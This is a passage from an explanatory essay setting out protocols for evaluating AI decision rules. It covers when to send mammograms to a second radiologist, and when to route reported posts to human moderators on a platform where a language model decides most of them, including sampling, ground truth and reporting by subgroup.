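The programme first runs the current software on old scans from women it has followed for at least three years, then draws the curves for both rules. If second readers rarely found a cancer on the scans that only the trained rule would select, the programme can stop there.

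Otherwise the programme runs both rules for a year. Suppose both pick the same 9,000 scans for a second reading, and each also picks 5,000 that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 5% of all scans. The programme gives second readings to all 19,000, and the first radiologist doesn't know which scans will get one. If second readers find 15 missed cancers among the 5,000 scans that only the threshold picked and 40 among the 5,000 that only the trained rule picked, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The test requires 5,000 more second readings than using one rule alone, and every woman gets a second reader if either rule would have given her one.

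To test whether people and AI do better together, the programme also randomly assigns some centres to ordinary double reading without AI. Radiologists at these centres don't read elsewhere. The software scores every scan there but nobody sees the result, so the programme gets readings by people alone and verdicts by the AI alone on the same scans. The programme has to fix the cut-off for the AI-alone verdicts in advance.

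The programme takes its ground truth from biopsies, cancer registry records and the next screening round. When a cancer turns up later, a panel judges whether it was visible on the earlier scan, without knowing the AI's score or the original decisions.

If the programme later lets the AI clear some scans alone, it should have radiologists read a random sample of them. Finding no cancers in a sample of n scans rules out a rate above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.2 per 1,000, the rate in MASAI among low-scoring women, radiologists would have to read 15,000 scans without finding a cancer. The programme can reduce that number by sampling scans near the cut-off more heavily and adjusting for the uneven sampling in the analysis. It also needs the registry, because radiologists may miss the same cancers as the AI.

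The results should include separate figures by age, breast density, ethnicity, scanner and type of cancer, with a confidence interval for each difference. They should also show how much radiologists vary. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect large differences. In its model, a worker does best by leaving either all of her work to the AI or none of it, so a small difference in her ability to catch its errors can switch her from one to the other. An average over people who behave so differently would describe none of them, which is why the results should show the variation. But a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year sees only about 30 cancers, so the programme shouldn't rank individuals on one year's misses.

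The programme should also report how long women wait for their letters, including the 5% who wait longest, because a rule that sends more scans to arbitration can badly delay a minority without changing the average wait much.

After launch, the programme checks each week what share of scans each rule sends to a second reader. It still gives a random 1% of the remaining scans a second reading, to keep learning about scans the rule leaves to one person. Before every software update, it runs the new version on a fixed set of old scans and resets the cut-offs if necessary.

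### A protocol for a platform

On a platform where a language model decides most reported posts and people decide the rest, clear-cut errors are common enough that a test can use much smaller samples. However, the platform has to create its own ground truth.

The platform draws a random sample of posts in each language, including posts that the model left up and that nobody reported. Two policy experts rule on each post without seeing the model's answer or the reviewer's, and a third settles disagreements. The platform reports how often the experts disagreed, since a model or a moderator can't be expected to be more consistent than they are. With 2,000 posts per language and an error rate of 8%, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. Covering the 24 official languages of the EU takes 48,000 posts. At two minutes per ruling, the first two experts need 3,200 hours in total, which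 a large platform can afford to pay for.

The platform then assigns each moderator to work either with or without the model's output on the screen for several months, and both groups judge the same posts. The platform can compare how the model alone, moderators alone and AI-assisted moderators perform on each kind of post, and use the results to tune a threshold and train a router.

In the live comparison, the threshold and the router get equal moderator hours rather than equal numbers of posts, because some posts take much longer to review. They also need separate queues. In a shared queue, a rule that sent too many posts to people would delay the other rule's posts too, and the test would hide the damage. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies handover to busy experts, where the harm from sending one more case depends on the current workload. To separate the queues, the platform can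 split its moderators at random into two teams with the same mix of languages and shifts.

For posts near the cut-off, the platform decides at random whether to send each one to a person. It excludes severe categories, such as credible threats of violence, and sends all uncertain posts in those categories to people. Each rule's score counts the permitted posts that the system wrongly removes and the harm that posts do while they wait, measured by their views and severity, so a rule that makes accurate decisions a day too late would score badly.

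The platform publishes the results by language, dialect, topic and type of error (wrongful removal or missed violation). It reports how much results vary between moderators without naming them, and keeps individual records out of performance reviews. It lists appeals in a separate table because they come from people who chose to complain.

After launch, experts keep ruling on a small random sample of all posts every week, including posts no person has seen. When the platform replaces its model, it runs the old and new versions side by side on recent posts. Experts then need to rule only on a sample of the posts where the decisions differ.
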